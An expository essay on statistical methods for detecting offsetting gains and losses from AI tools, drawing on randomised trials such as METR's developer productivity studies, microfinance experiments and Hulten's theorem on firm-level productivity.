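Suppose the half-and-half trial included equal numbers of novices and experts, and that with the tool the experts' success rate fell from 60% to 40% while the novices' rose from 40% to 60%. The average effect is still zero, but the tool must have harmed at least 20% of the experts, or at least 10% of all participants.

The upper limit stays at 50%, the average of 60% for the experts and 40% for the novices. Traits that predict who gains or loses from the tool raise the lower limit, but lowering the upper limit requires traits that predict who succeeds. For example, if the experts had succeeded 90% of the time with and without the tool, and the novices 10% of the time, the tool could have harmed at most 10% of either group, because few experts failed with it and few novices succeeded without it.

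Kallus proved that averaging the limits across subgroups in this way gives the narrowest range the data allow without further assumptions. The range narrows to a single number only in unusual cases, such as when everyone in each subgroup has the same outcome without the tool.

Kallus applied the method to an experiment that gave unemployed people in France standard benefits, publicly run job counselling or privately run counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. Public counselling did slightly better than private counselling on average, so a government might well switch to it. Without information about the job seekers, the lower limit on the share who would lose from the switch was zero. When Kallus took their characteristics into account, the limit and the bottom of its confidence interval both rose above zero. The characteristics predicted little and the range of possible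 shares stayed wide. Even so, the result was enough to establish that the switch would harm some people despite its positive average effect, but not to identify them.

### Comparing whole distributions

Most measures of productivity, such as hours or earnings, fall on a scale, but any threshold on that scale turns them into a measure of success or failure. If 25% of workers without a tool finish fewer than ten jobs a day, and 40% of workers with it do, then the tool pushed at least 15% of workers below ten. A researcher can try every threshold and keep the one with the biggest gap. This can reveal that a tool makes fast workers faster and slow workers slower, even when the average doesn't change.

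Kaji and Cao (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, used whole distributions to reanalyse a microfinance experiment in rural Ethiopia. The experimenters had randomly assigned 34 local districts to receive access to small loans and another 33 to a control group. Households in the districts with loans owned livestock worth an average of 226.50 birr (about $26) more, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval: −12.43 to 469.69).

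Kaji and Cao wanted to know how the loans affected households that would have owned little livestock without them. Nobody can identify those households in the districts with loans, but it is possible to calculate a minimum for the average effect on them. This minimum is the average for the poorer half of the households with loans minus the average for the poorer half of the control households. Even if the loans changed which households were poorer, the households of interest can't have ended up with less on average than the poorer half of the loan group, because no other half of that group has a lower average.

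The same comparison can be made for the poorest third or the poorest nine tenths. The minimum effect was significantly above zero for every such group from the poorest 27% to the poorest 99.9%. A few households with very large herds probably made the overall average too noisy to be significant. The average in this experiment therefore hid a widespread gain, and Kaji and Cao could explain the insignificant result without finding that any households lost.

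Kaji and Cao had more trouble finding losers in the Connecticut welfare reform that Bitler and colleagues studied. A year into the reform, at least 13% of the women in the bottom 55% of earners were earning more because of it. Kaji and Cao could not establish from the earnings distributions alone that anybody earned less. They then added an assumption from economic theory, that women who didn't work under the new rules would not have worked under the old ones either. Under this assumption, at least 12% of the women who would have earned more than $4,500 in the quarter under the old rules earned less because of the reform.

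Some offsetting effects do not change the distribution of output. Suppose a tool raises half of the workers from 40 units of output to 60 and lowers the other half from 60 to 40. Every worker's output changes by 20 units, but in both the treatment and control groups, half the workers produce 40 units and half produce 60. Comparing the distributions can therefore provide evidence of an effect but cannot rule one out. To detect the swap, a researcher needs information about the workers from before the trial.

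### Planned subgroups

The simplest approach is to choose and register a few subgroups in advance, then measure the effect in each one. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a study of experiments in online retail, grouped buyers, sellers and products by traits recorded before the experiments began. The estimates suggested larger gains for smaller and newer sellers, but were less precise than the study's other results. The traits need to be recorded beforehand because researchers who grouped people by how much they used the tool during the trial would have no matching group to compare them with. People without the tool never had the chance to become heavy users.

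A planned comparison can also provide evidence against offsetting effects. At Alibaba, customer ratings seemed to rise for the weakest agents and fall for the strongest. But Ni and colleagues also found that agents in every performance quintile identified customers' problems faster when they had access to the assistant. The time they took fell by between 3.9% for the strongest quintile and 10.9% for the middle one. The gains on that measure were unequal, but no quintile had a loss that would offset them.

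The proper test of whether a tool affects two groups differently is whether the difference between the two effects is larger than chance would produce. A common mistake is to check only whether each group's effect is statistically significant. Suppose a tool raises output by 10% in one group (p = 0.04) and by 8% in another (p = 0.10). The two results are nearly the same, but researchers who make this mistake would report that the tool works for the first group and not for the second. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake as one reason why so many small studies appear to find differences between groups.

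Choosing comparisons in advance protects against wishful thinking, but it limits researchers to differences they thought to look for. If the Kenyan trial had been registered only to compare men with women, researchers would have missed the split between strong and weak businesses.

### Machine learning with held-out data

Researchers who don't know which groups might gain or lose can use an algorithm to search for them. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that guards against mistaking chance differences for real ones. The researchers split the data at random and train a model on one part to predict who will benefit. They apply the model to the other part, sort the people in it into fifths by predicted benefit, and measure the actual effect in each fifth. Because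 the model wasn't trained on these people, chance variation in their outcomes can't have shaped its predictions. The researchers repeat this for 250 random splits and report the medians, so that nobody can choose the split with the most favorable results.

Chernozhukov and colleagues tried their method on a campaign to increase childhood vaccination in the Indian state of Haryana. The campaign combined phone credit for parents, text-message reminders and local ambassadors. On average, it raised measles vaccinations by about 2.8 a month per village, from a base of 7.3. In the fifth of villages with the highest predicted benefit, it added 13.2 a month. In the fifth with the lowest, it reduced vaccinations by 8.0 (95% interval −13.4 to −2.6). The villages that gained most had started with low vaccination rates. The researchers suggest that in the others, small payments and social pressure may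 have displaced parents' own motivation.

Only 25 villages received the full campaign, about five in each fifth, so the exact figures are less certain than the intervals suggest. But the experiment illustrates how a good average result can hide a substantial loss that nobody had predicted. The researchers had no theory about where the campaign would work best, and low vaccination rates could equally have been a sign that parents would resist it.

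An earlier draft of *Generic Machine Learning Inference* (2017) examines access to microcredit in Morocco. The loans had no significant average effect on household business profits. Profits rose by about 10,700 dirhams in the fifth of households with the highest predicted benefit, which was more than the average household's entire profit. In the bottom fifth they fell by about 1,200 dirhams, but the interval around that estimate ran from a loss of 7,300 to a gain of 5,000. This looks more like a large gain for a few households and little or no effect on many others than like gains offset by losses. The paper also mentions experiments in which apparent differences between hand-picked subgroups disappeared under its procedure.

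The procedure can find false differences in effects or miss real ones. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports an intervention with almost no average effect on one measure of job seekers' beliefs (p = 0.915) but very strong evidence that the effect varied (p < 0.001). However, for each outcome, the researchers chose the learning method that found the most variation and took its estimate from the best-performing split. The medians are meant to prevent this kind of choice. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that algorithms can miss real differences in small samples with many recorded traits. No algorithm can find a difference that depends on something nobody recorded.

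### Many tasks for one person

Because people use a general-purpose tool repeatedly, its effect can be tested on each person separately. A worker can list their next hundred tasks and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to use the tool. Comparing the tasks done with and without it estimates the tool's average effect for that worker, and separate comparisons for drafting or debugging estimate its effect on each kind of task. In an experiment that randomised tasks this way, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

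This method comes closer than the others to measuring an individual effect. If one worker gains as much as another loses, the two effects cancel out in an ordinary trial's average, but this method gives a separate result for each worker. It still can't measure the effect on a single task, because a worker can't do the same task for the first time both with and without the tool.

When a study randomly assigns each worker's tasks to be done with or without AI, the main difficulty is that tasks affect each other. If a programmer lets an AI write some code on Monday and has to change it by hand on Tuesday, the extra time spent understanding it makes working without AI look slower. The result also covers only tasks that the worker was willing to have randomly assigned.

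### The sample each comparison needs

Subgroup comparisons need much more data than averages do. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman works through the simplest case. Half of $N$ people get the tool, and each half contains equal numbers of two kinds of people, A and B. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average effect compares two groups of $N/2$ people, so its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

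$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The difference between the effect on A and the effect on B involves four groups of $N/4$ people, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

When a study's sample is split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the tool's effects on them is about twice that of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

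The first three rows below are Gelman's examples, and the last adds a case where the effects cancel out. The final column gives the sample needed to detect the difference, as a multiple of the sample needed to detect an average effect of 20.

| Effect on A | Effect on B | Average effect | Difference | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
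| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 20 | −20 | 0 | 40 | the same |

As the last row shows, a study large enough to detect an average gain of 20 is also large enough to detect a gain of 20 in one half of the people that cancels a loss of 20 in the other. But the researchers have to know exactly how to divide people. If a quarter of each group belongs in the other, the measured effects shrink to 10 and −10, and the study needs four times as many people. If the division is unrelated to who gains, comparing the groups won't reveal the offsetting effects at any sample size.

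It is even harder to detect that a tool helps some people more than others. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a guide for medical researchers, gives sample sizes for a treatment with an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference in effect of 0.6 between two groups takes 664 people, a difference of 0.3 takes 2,656, and a difference of 0.15 takes 10,624. Few workplace experiments with AI have anywhere near 10,000 participants.

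Gelman also calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because in a study this small only an exaggerated result can pass the significance test.

The same arithmetic applies to one worker who tosses a coin before each task to decide whether to use the tool. If their task times typically vary by 50% around the average, they need about 100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 28% change in average time. With 25 tasks, the change would have to be 56% for the same chance of detection.

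### False findings from searching

If the overall estimate is exactly zero, splitting the sample into any two equal halves gives estimates that are equal in size and opposite in sign, unless both are zero. This happens even if the tool has no effect. Evidence of offsetting effects therefore has to come from the size of the two estimates relative to their random error, not from their opposite signs.

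Searching through many subgroups makes a false finding more likely. If a tool has no effect and researchers divide people in 20 unrelated ways, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one difference significant at the usual 5% level. Data Colada imagines a researcher who is disappointed by p = 0.14, splits the sample at the median of "father's age" and gets p = 0.048. Gelman describes such comparisons as an "escape valve" for studies whose main result didn't work out.

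A vendor would want to claim that a tool's average hides large effects after a disappointing trial, and with enough subgroups, at least one will nearly always seem to support the claim. A subgroup finding is credible if the researchers named the subgroup beforehand, or if the difference appears again in data they had not searched. Holding data back leaves less for the analysis, a loss that Chernozhukov and colleagues put at roughly half the sample in a simple test for varying effects.

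### Using the tool only where it helps

Suppose researchers have reliable estimates for several groups of people or tasks. Group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the total, and the tool changes its success rate by $\tau_k$. Using the tool everywhere gives the average effect, $\sum_k w_k \tau_k$. Using it only where the effect is positive removes the negative terms, so the extra gain is

$$\sum_k w_k \max(\tau_k, 0) - \sum_k w_k \tau_k = \sum_k w_k \max(-\tau_k, 0)$$

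For a task with success or failure, the right-hand side equals Kallus's lower limit on the share harmed. Both are 10% in the example with experts and novices. If only the novices use the tool, 60% of each group succeed, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 60%.

Even this rule may be wrong for some people. Up to 40% of the experts might have failed alone but succeeded with the tool, and up to 40% of the novices might have done the reverse. Knowing more precisely who gains could therefore raise the success rate by as much as another 40 percentage points, or not at all.

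In Haryana, withholding the campaign from the fifth of villages where it reduced vaccinations would have saved money and raised the average gain from about 2.8 vaccinations a month to about 4.4. Across all villages, the campaign produced fewer vaccinations per dollar than the ordinary service, but in the two fifths where it worked best, the cost per vaccination was about the same with or without it.

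These calculations treat the estimates as correct, but an estimate that looks good enough to act on is more likely than most to be too high. Still, a manager can make a sensible choice without a statistically significant result. Suppose a tool helps one half of a workforce as much as it harms the other, and a study of it is so small that it has only a 10% chance of finding a significant result. If the manager chose the two halves in advance and gives the tool to the one with the better estimate, the tool will go to the half it helps about 76% of the time. This advantage largely disappears if the manager first tried 20 ways of dividing the staff and kept the one with the largest estimated difference.

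Many organisations use the simpler rule of giving a tool first to the people who are doing worst. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) uses simulated medical data to compare rules based on the estimated effect of treatment with rules based only on patients' risk without treatment. Only the rules based on estimated effect improved steadily as the sample grew. Putting the worst performers first works if they also gain the most, as with many customer-service agents, but in Kenya it would have directed the assistant to the businesses that the assistant harmed.

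Limiting who uses a tool adds little when the tool harms few people. Kaji and Cao considered offering the Ethiopian loans only to households with less livestock than some cutoff, and looked for the cutoff that would do the most good in the worst case. They assumed that each household with access cost the lender 100 birr. The best cutoff excluded only the richest 4% of households. When they instead gave losses 10% more weight than gains and left out the lending cost, it excluded about 7%.

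## How people's choices about when to use a tool change the average

People who have an AI assistant mostly decide for themselves when to use it. If they choose well, they skip the harmful uses and keep the gains. Their choices also affect what researchers can measure, because someone who refuses to do a job without the tool won't submit that job to a trial where they might have to.

### The choice rule

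A person who wants to save time should use a tool for a task if the saving they expect is greater than the cost of using it:

$$\hat{s}_i > c_i$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the saving the person expects on task $i$, and $c_i$ is the fee, setup effort or other burden of using the tool. Both are shares of the time the task would take without the tool. The actual saving, $s_i$, may differ from $\hat{s}_i$, and only $s_i$ affects the average.

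Suppose that every task takes equally long without the tool, that the tool is free to use, and that the actual time savings are spread evenly from −40% (the task takes 40% longer) to +40%.

| How people use the tool | Share of tasks done with it | Average saving on those tasks | Average saving on all tasks studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| For everything | all | 0 | 0 |
| Only where it saves time | one half | 20% | 10% |
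| For everything, but the study misses the best quarter of tasks | all | −10% | −10% |
| Only where it saves time, but the study misses the best quarter of tasks | one third | 10% | 3.3% |

Someone who uses the tool for everything saves nothing on average, while someone who uses it only where it helps saves 10%. Suppose a researcher plans to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without the tool, and people keep the quarter of tasks on which it would save them more than 20% out of the study. Savings on the remaining tasks range from −40% to +20%. If people use the tool for all of these, the researcher will measure a loss of 10%, even though people who choose when to use it save 10% in their ordinary work. If the researcher lets people decide when to use it, the measured saving will be 3.3%, a third of what they save in their ordinary work.

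Setup time makes people more selective about when to use a tool. If setup takes 10% of a task's usual time, the tool is worth using only for the three eighths of tasks where it saves more than that, and the average net saving falls to 5.6%. With or without setup time, the least suitable task that a sensible user gives to the tool brings almost no net gain. A large average gain among current uses therefore doesn't mean that people should use the tool more.

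### What breaks the rule

People can be wrong about how much a tool helps them. If someone overestimates every saving by $b$ percentage points, they use the tool wherever the actual saving is above $-b$. For values of $b$ up to 40, their average saving in per cent is

$$\frac{1}{80}\int_{-b}^{40} s \, ds = 10 - \frac{b^2}{160}$$

Someone who overestimates the tool's saving by 20 points on every task still saves an average of 7.5%, compared with 10% without the error, because the extra tasks they use it for involve fairly small losses. Someone who overestimates it by 40 points uses the tool for everything and saves nothing. Errors that differ between tasks can do more damage. Someone who used the tool for all the tasks where it wasted time, and no others, would lose 10%.

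Requiring employees to use a tool has the same result as the 40-point overestimate, even if none of them overestimates the tool. Habit can also keep people using a tool for work it no longer suits, or avoiding it because an older version failed. As the tool improves, people lose more by avoiding it.

The time needed to learn a tool can stop people from using it even when it would help them. Suppose an assistant takes ten hours to learn to use well and then saves 20% of the time on suitable tasks. A worker with 20 hours of such tasks a week gets the ten hours back in two and a half weeks. A worker with two hours a week needs 25 weeks, and by then a new version may have made some of what they learned useless. The second worker might reasonably never start, although the tool would save them the same share of time on each task.

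### High returns without adoption

In Kenya, hybrid maize greatly raised average farm profits, yet many farmers didn't plant it. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri 2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2011) offers a simple explanation: both the benefits and the costs of hybrid seed differ between farmers, and those with low net returns don't adopt it.

The farmers who would have gained most from hybrid maize, before costs, were among those who didn't plant it. Suri attributes this to poor infrastructure, which made the seed expensive for them to obtain. Another group had lower returns but did plant it. A third group had returns of about zero and planted it in some years but not others, as the choice rule predicts for people at the margin.

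Suppose hybrid seed would add $40 to profits, before costs, for half of farmers and $20 for the other half. Obtaining it costs the first group $50 and the second $5, so only the second group plants it. A researcher who looks only at users sees an average gain of $20 before costs, while the average for all farmers would be $30. By making the seed cheaper to obtain, better roads would bring in the farmers who gain most, but telling farmers about its benefits would achieve nothing if they already know them and the seed costs them too much.

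Suri concludes that the farmers' decisions were largely rational, based on a statistical model of which farmers used hybrid seed in which years rather than a randomized experiment. Farmers could also judge their results more easily than most users of office software can, because they could weigh a harvest and compare it with the previous year's.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

The best evidence that people can misjudge a tool while using it comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who help maintain large, publicly available software projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code.

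Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and broke up those likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

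The developers completed 246 tasks. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer than the others, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks assigned to the AI group by coin toss happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure is adjusted for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was off by about 40 percentage points. Outsiders did no better, with 34 economists predicting average savings of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

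If developers had used AI only when it saved time, the option to use it could not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues make this point, and consider over-optimism a likely reason the developers used AI too much. In a sample of screen recordings, developers used AI in about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to.

Suppose the time savings on the developers' tasks in the earlier example had been spread evenly from −59% to +21%. Using AI for everything would then have added 19% to their time, while using it only where it helped would have saved about 3%. Under that assumption, most of the benefit of choosing well comes from avoiding losses, and even perfect choices would make the tool only slightly useful for this work.

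The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and solved it by hand.

There are also signs of gains among the losses. The slowdown seemed to be worse on the kinds of task a developer knew best. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. But the trial was too small to measure such differences reliably, and the three-hour estimate may be unreliable because the developers misjudged AI's effect by so much.

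Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Someone who prefers a relaxed hour to a strenuous 50 minutes isn't making a mistake, so the choice rule should count effort as well as time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because developers who knowingly traded speed for comfort wouldn't have reported that they were faster.

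The developers also knew they were in an experiment, and several said this had sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Comparing them with the developers who used AI as normal didn't clearly show how much this mattered.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an independent reanalysis, examines how far one trial of this size can support a general claim. Trials of similar treatments often give different results because the participants and conditions differ. The reanalysis assumes that trials of AI tools vary about as much as trials in medicine and economics, and finds a 66% to 79% probability that AI of that period slowed people down on average across such settings. With only one trial, this estimate depends heavily on the assumed variation. The reanalysis also finds that the 16 developers in the trial were probably slower with AI, so METR's result is good evidence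 about them but much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

### Withheld tasks in the follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they don't trust them.

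| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include zero. A reader who took the figure for new developers at face value might conclude that AI made almost no difference to them.

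The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. If developers were right about which tasks AI would speed up, the experiment left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, as in the example where people withhold the best quarter of their tasks.

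METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the hardest ones, the finished tasks in the group without AI were easier than average, which made AI look less useful than it was.

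Timing tasks had also become harder because developers increasingly used agents, AI systems that carry out a job in many steps without supervision. While an agent worked on one task, the developer often did something else, so it was unclear how many minutes to record for the first task. Developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, sometimes depended on whether they had AI.

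METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, and that developers were gaining more by early 2026 than a year earlier. That is likely, but the argument about withheld tasks assumes that developers can recognise the tasks on which AI helps most. In the first trial, these developers' colleagues, and some of the developers themselves, were wrong even about whether AI helped. If the developers chose which tasks to withhold based on beliefs unrelated to how much time AI would actually save, losing those tasks would not have biased the estimate.

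*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), by an independent blogger, provides a partial check using the experiment's public data. Tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour took about 12% less time with AI. Other tasks took about 5% less, and the saving over the whole sample was 6%. We would expect this pattern if the developers' predictions were partly right.

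The check is weak. TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. AI can save an hour only on a task that would take more than an hour by hand, so the comparison may reflect task length as much as developers' ability to tell where AI helps.

TFD also estimated an effect for each developer, and the largest was a saving of 25%. The average developer contributed only about 14 tasks, far too few to measure one person's saving precisely. The statistical model therefore pulls each estimate towards the overall average, so the true differences between developers may be larger or smaller than estimated.

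In a final calculation, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the best cases observed. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, and the figure is not its best guess, but it shows that missing tasks could plausibly hide much of the benefit.

### Measurements of newer models

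The 2025 slowdown does not apply to current tools. The developers in that trial used models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and METR's more recent work suggests large gains. Comparing people who have AI with people who don't has also become much harder, so researchers have begun to compare newer models with older ones instead.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and spent up to eight hours of active work on it. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

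This design solves the worst problems of the follow-up experiment. Participants can't withhold tasks when everyone does the same one, and enthusiasts have less reason to stay away when everyone gets a capable AI. But the researchers, rather than the participants, chose the task, so the result can't show how often participants would face a task like it in their own jobs. It also can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

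A study of ordinary work found much less difference between models. In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used another Claude model, Opus 4.8, throughout. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by only 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

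This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Most of the developers who lost Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8, a stronger replacement than the Opus 4.6 used in the pilot. Before Fable 5 came out, projects already accepted about 93% of these developers' changes within a week, which left little room for improvement. As Hua points out, people may also give their hardest tasks to the strongest model, which makes its results look worse than they would on a fixed set of tasks.

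In the three days before the suspension, the developers used Fable 5 for 82% of the code changes in the study. In the two weeks after it came back, they used it for 27%. Perhaps they were trying it out at first because it was new, and later saved it for work where it was worth using, though some may have got used to the replacement.

Another approach is to study a whole organisation whose staff use AI as they see fit. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. If that estimate is right, AI alone made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast as before.

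The estimates in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowered the central estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment has no control group, but it avoids the problem of withheld tasks because it includes whatever Anthropic's staff chose to do with AI, good or bad.

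The METR researcher Kwa (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in July by a different method. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of a typical researcher there. Others at METR disagree. This work doesn't give a reliable figure for how much time current AI saves the average programmer, let alone the average office worker, but it makes it unlikely that skilled developers at Anthropic are still 19% slower with AI.

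### Who gains and who adopts

The average effect in a randomised trial includes people who would never have chosen the tool. In an ordinary workplace, most users wanted it. If people choose well, the average gain among users will be larger than the trial average. In Suri's study, by contrast, farmers who planted hybrid maize gained less from it than some of the farmers who went without would have.

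The people who gain most from AI in a trial aren't necessarily those who use it most. Inexperienced customer-service agents gained more than experienced ones, but this doesn't show that beginners will use AI more. In Kenya, weaker business owners used their AI assistant about as much as stronger ones did, although it made their businesses do worse. How much people use a tool is evidence of how much they expect to benefit from it, but those expectations can be wrong. The developers in METR's trial expected AI to speed up their work, and it slowed them down.

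Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The typical respondent thought AI had made their tasks three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by less, between 1.4 and 2 times. People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger increases in value.

That last result has at least three possible explanations. People may use AI heavily because their work suits it, or they may have become better at using it with practice. Enthusiasm may also lead people both to use AI more and to overestimate what it does for them. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody measured the respondents' actual output. METR looked closely at seven people who had given especially large estimates and could examine the public work of two. It was confident that both had overstated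 the gain.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and these volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI.

The survey therefore probably overstates the average gain, because keen users were likely to answer questions about AI, while the follow-up experiment probably understates it, because they were unlikely to give up AI for half of their tasks. An employer deciding whether to buy a tool for people who have asked for it should expect more than METR's 4% saving for new developers. An employer thinking of giving it to everyone shouldn't expect them to work three times as fast.

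METR is looking for evidence that depends less on volunteers' willingness to work without AI. In its *Notes*, METR tries to set an upper limit on the gains using 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The transcripts show what people asked the AI to do, but researchers still have to estimate how long that work would have taken without it, and whether anyone would have done it at all.

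### Whether people learn to drop harmful uses

Gains and losses might cancel only until users learn what the tool is good for. The Kenyan farmers who switched in and out of hybrid maize had returns near zero, so they lost little by experimenting, and farmers had mostly stopped making the choices that caused larger losses.

Some developers do learn. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports advice from Quentin Anthony, who took part in METR's first trial, to use different models for different jobs, start new conversations often, and set a firm limit on the time spent with the AI. A time limit is sensible when developers don't know in advance which tasks will go badly, because it reduces the time they lose on a bad use even though it doesn't prevent one.

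The trial's results are less encouraging. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. After weeks of using AI on real tasks, the developers still believed it had saved them 20% of their time, only slightly less than the 24% they had forecast.

The developers in the trial may have had too little information to learn from. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a worker who tosses a coin before each task, it takes about 220 tasks to detect a 19% slowdown, and each developer completed about 15. Detecting a use that adds 50% to the time takes about 31 tasks.

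People will therefore probably learn to avoid the worst uses first. In the example with savings from −40% to +40%, someone who drops only the uses that lose more than 20% raises their average saving from zero to 7.5%, three quarters of what perfect choices would achieve. The smaller losses may last for years because each one is hard to notice. Losses are also hard to notice when they arrive late, as with code that takes longer to maintain, or when they fall on a colleague.

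Ten developers in METR's second experiment had returned from a group that took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. Later that year, these ten took 18% less time with it. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning to make better choices about when to use AI, because the tools had improved in the meantime, the developers could withhold tasks, and the second estimate is very uncertain.

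As AI models improve, some harmful uses become good ones without any effort from the user, so users have less need to learn which uses to avoid. Old lessons also become unreliable. A developer who learned in early 2025 not to use AI on familiar code was probably right at the time, but would probably lose a lot by following the same rule now.

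## How gains and losses in single tasks combine in a firm

A developer who writes code faster with AI doesn't necessarily help their employer release more software, because colleagues still have to review and test the code. The earlier example of a 40-hour week left out this problem. Its total was a sum of the time saved and lost on a fixed list of work, but a firm can move people from a task that has sped up to one that has slowed down, or drop the slow task. The firm's total gain depends on how well one kind of work can replace another.

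### Hulten's theorem

Economists usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a single firm, it says that small changes in the productivity of tasks change total output by

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx \sum_i s_i \, \Delta \ln A_i$$

Here $Y$ is the output the firm gets from the same total inputs, $A_i$ is its productivity in task $i$, and $s_i$ is that task's share of costs. $\Delta \ln$ means the change in the natural logarithm. For small changes, it nearly equals the percentage change. Doubling and halving give log changes of equal size and opposite sign.

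Each task's gain counts in proportion to what the firm spends on it. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example for a whole economy, in which a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive and total output falls by 2%. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) sets out the economy-wide version, which weights each industry by its sales relative to national output. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity use a similar sum.

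The theorem depends on the firm dividing its time so well that moving an hour from one task to another can't raise output. An extra hour then adds the same output in any task, so becoming 1% faster at a task that takes up a fifth of all hours is like having 0.2% more hours in total. If 1% more of every input gives 1% more output, the firm produces 0.2% more.

Many firms don't meet that condition. When a backlog of drafts is waiting for an editor, an extra hour of editing is worth much more than an extra hour of drafting, so weighting editing by the editor's share of the wage bill understates its importance. Something similar can happen between industries. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), where producers have only partial information about shocks and may face costly debt, even a sector with a small share of sales can greatly affect welfare.

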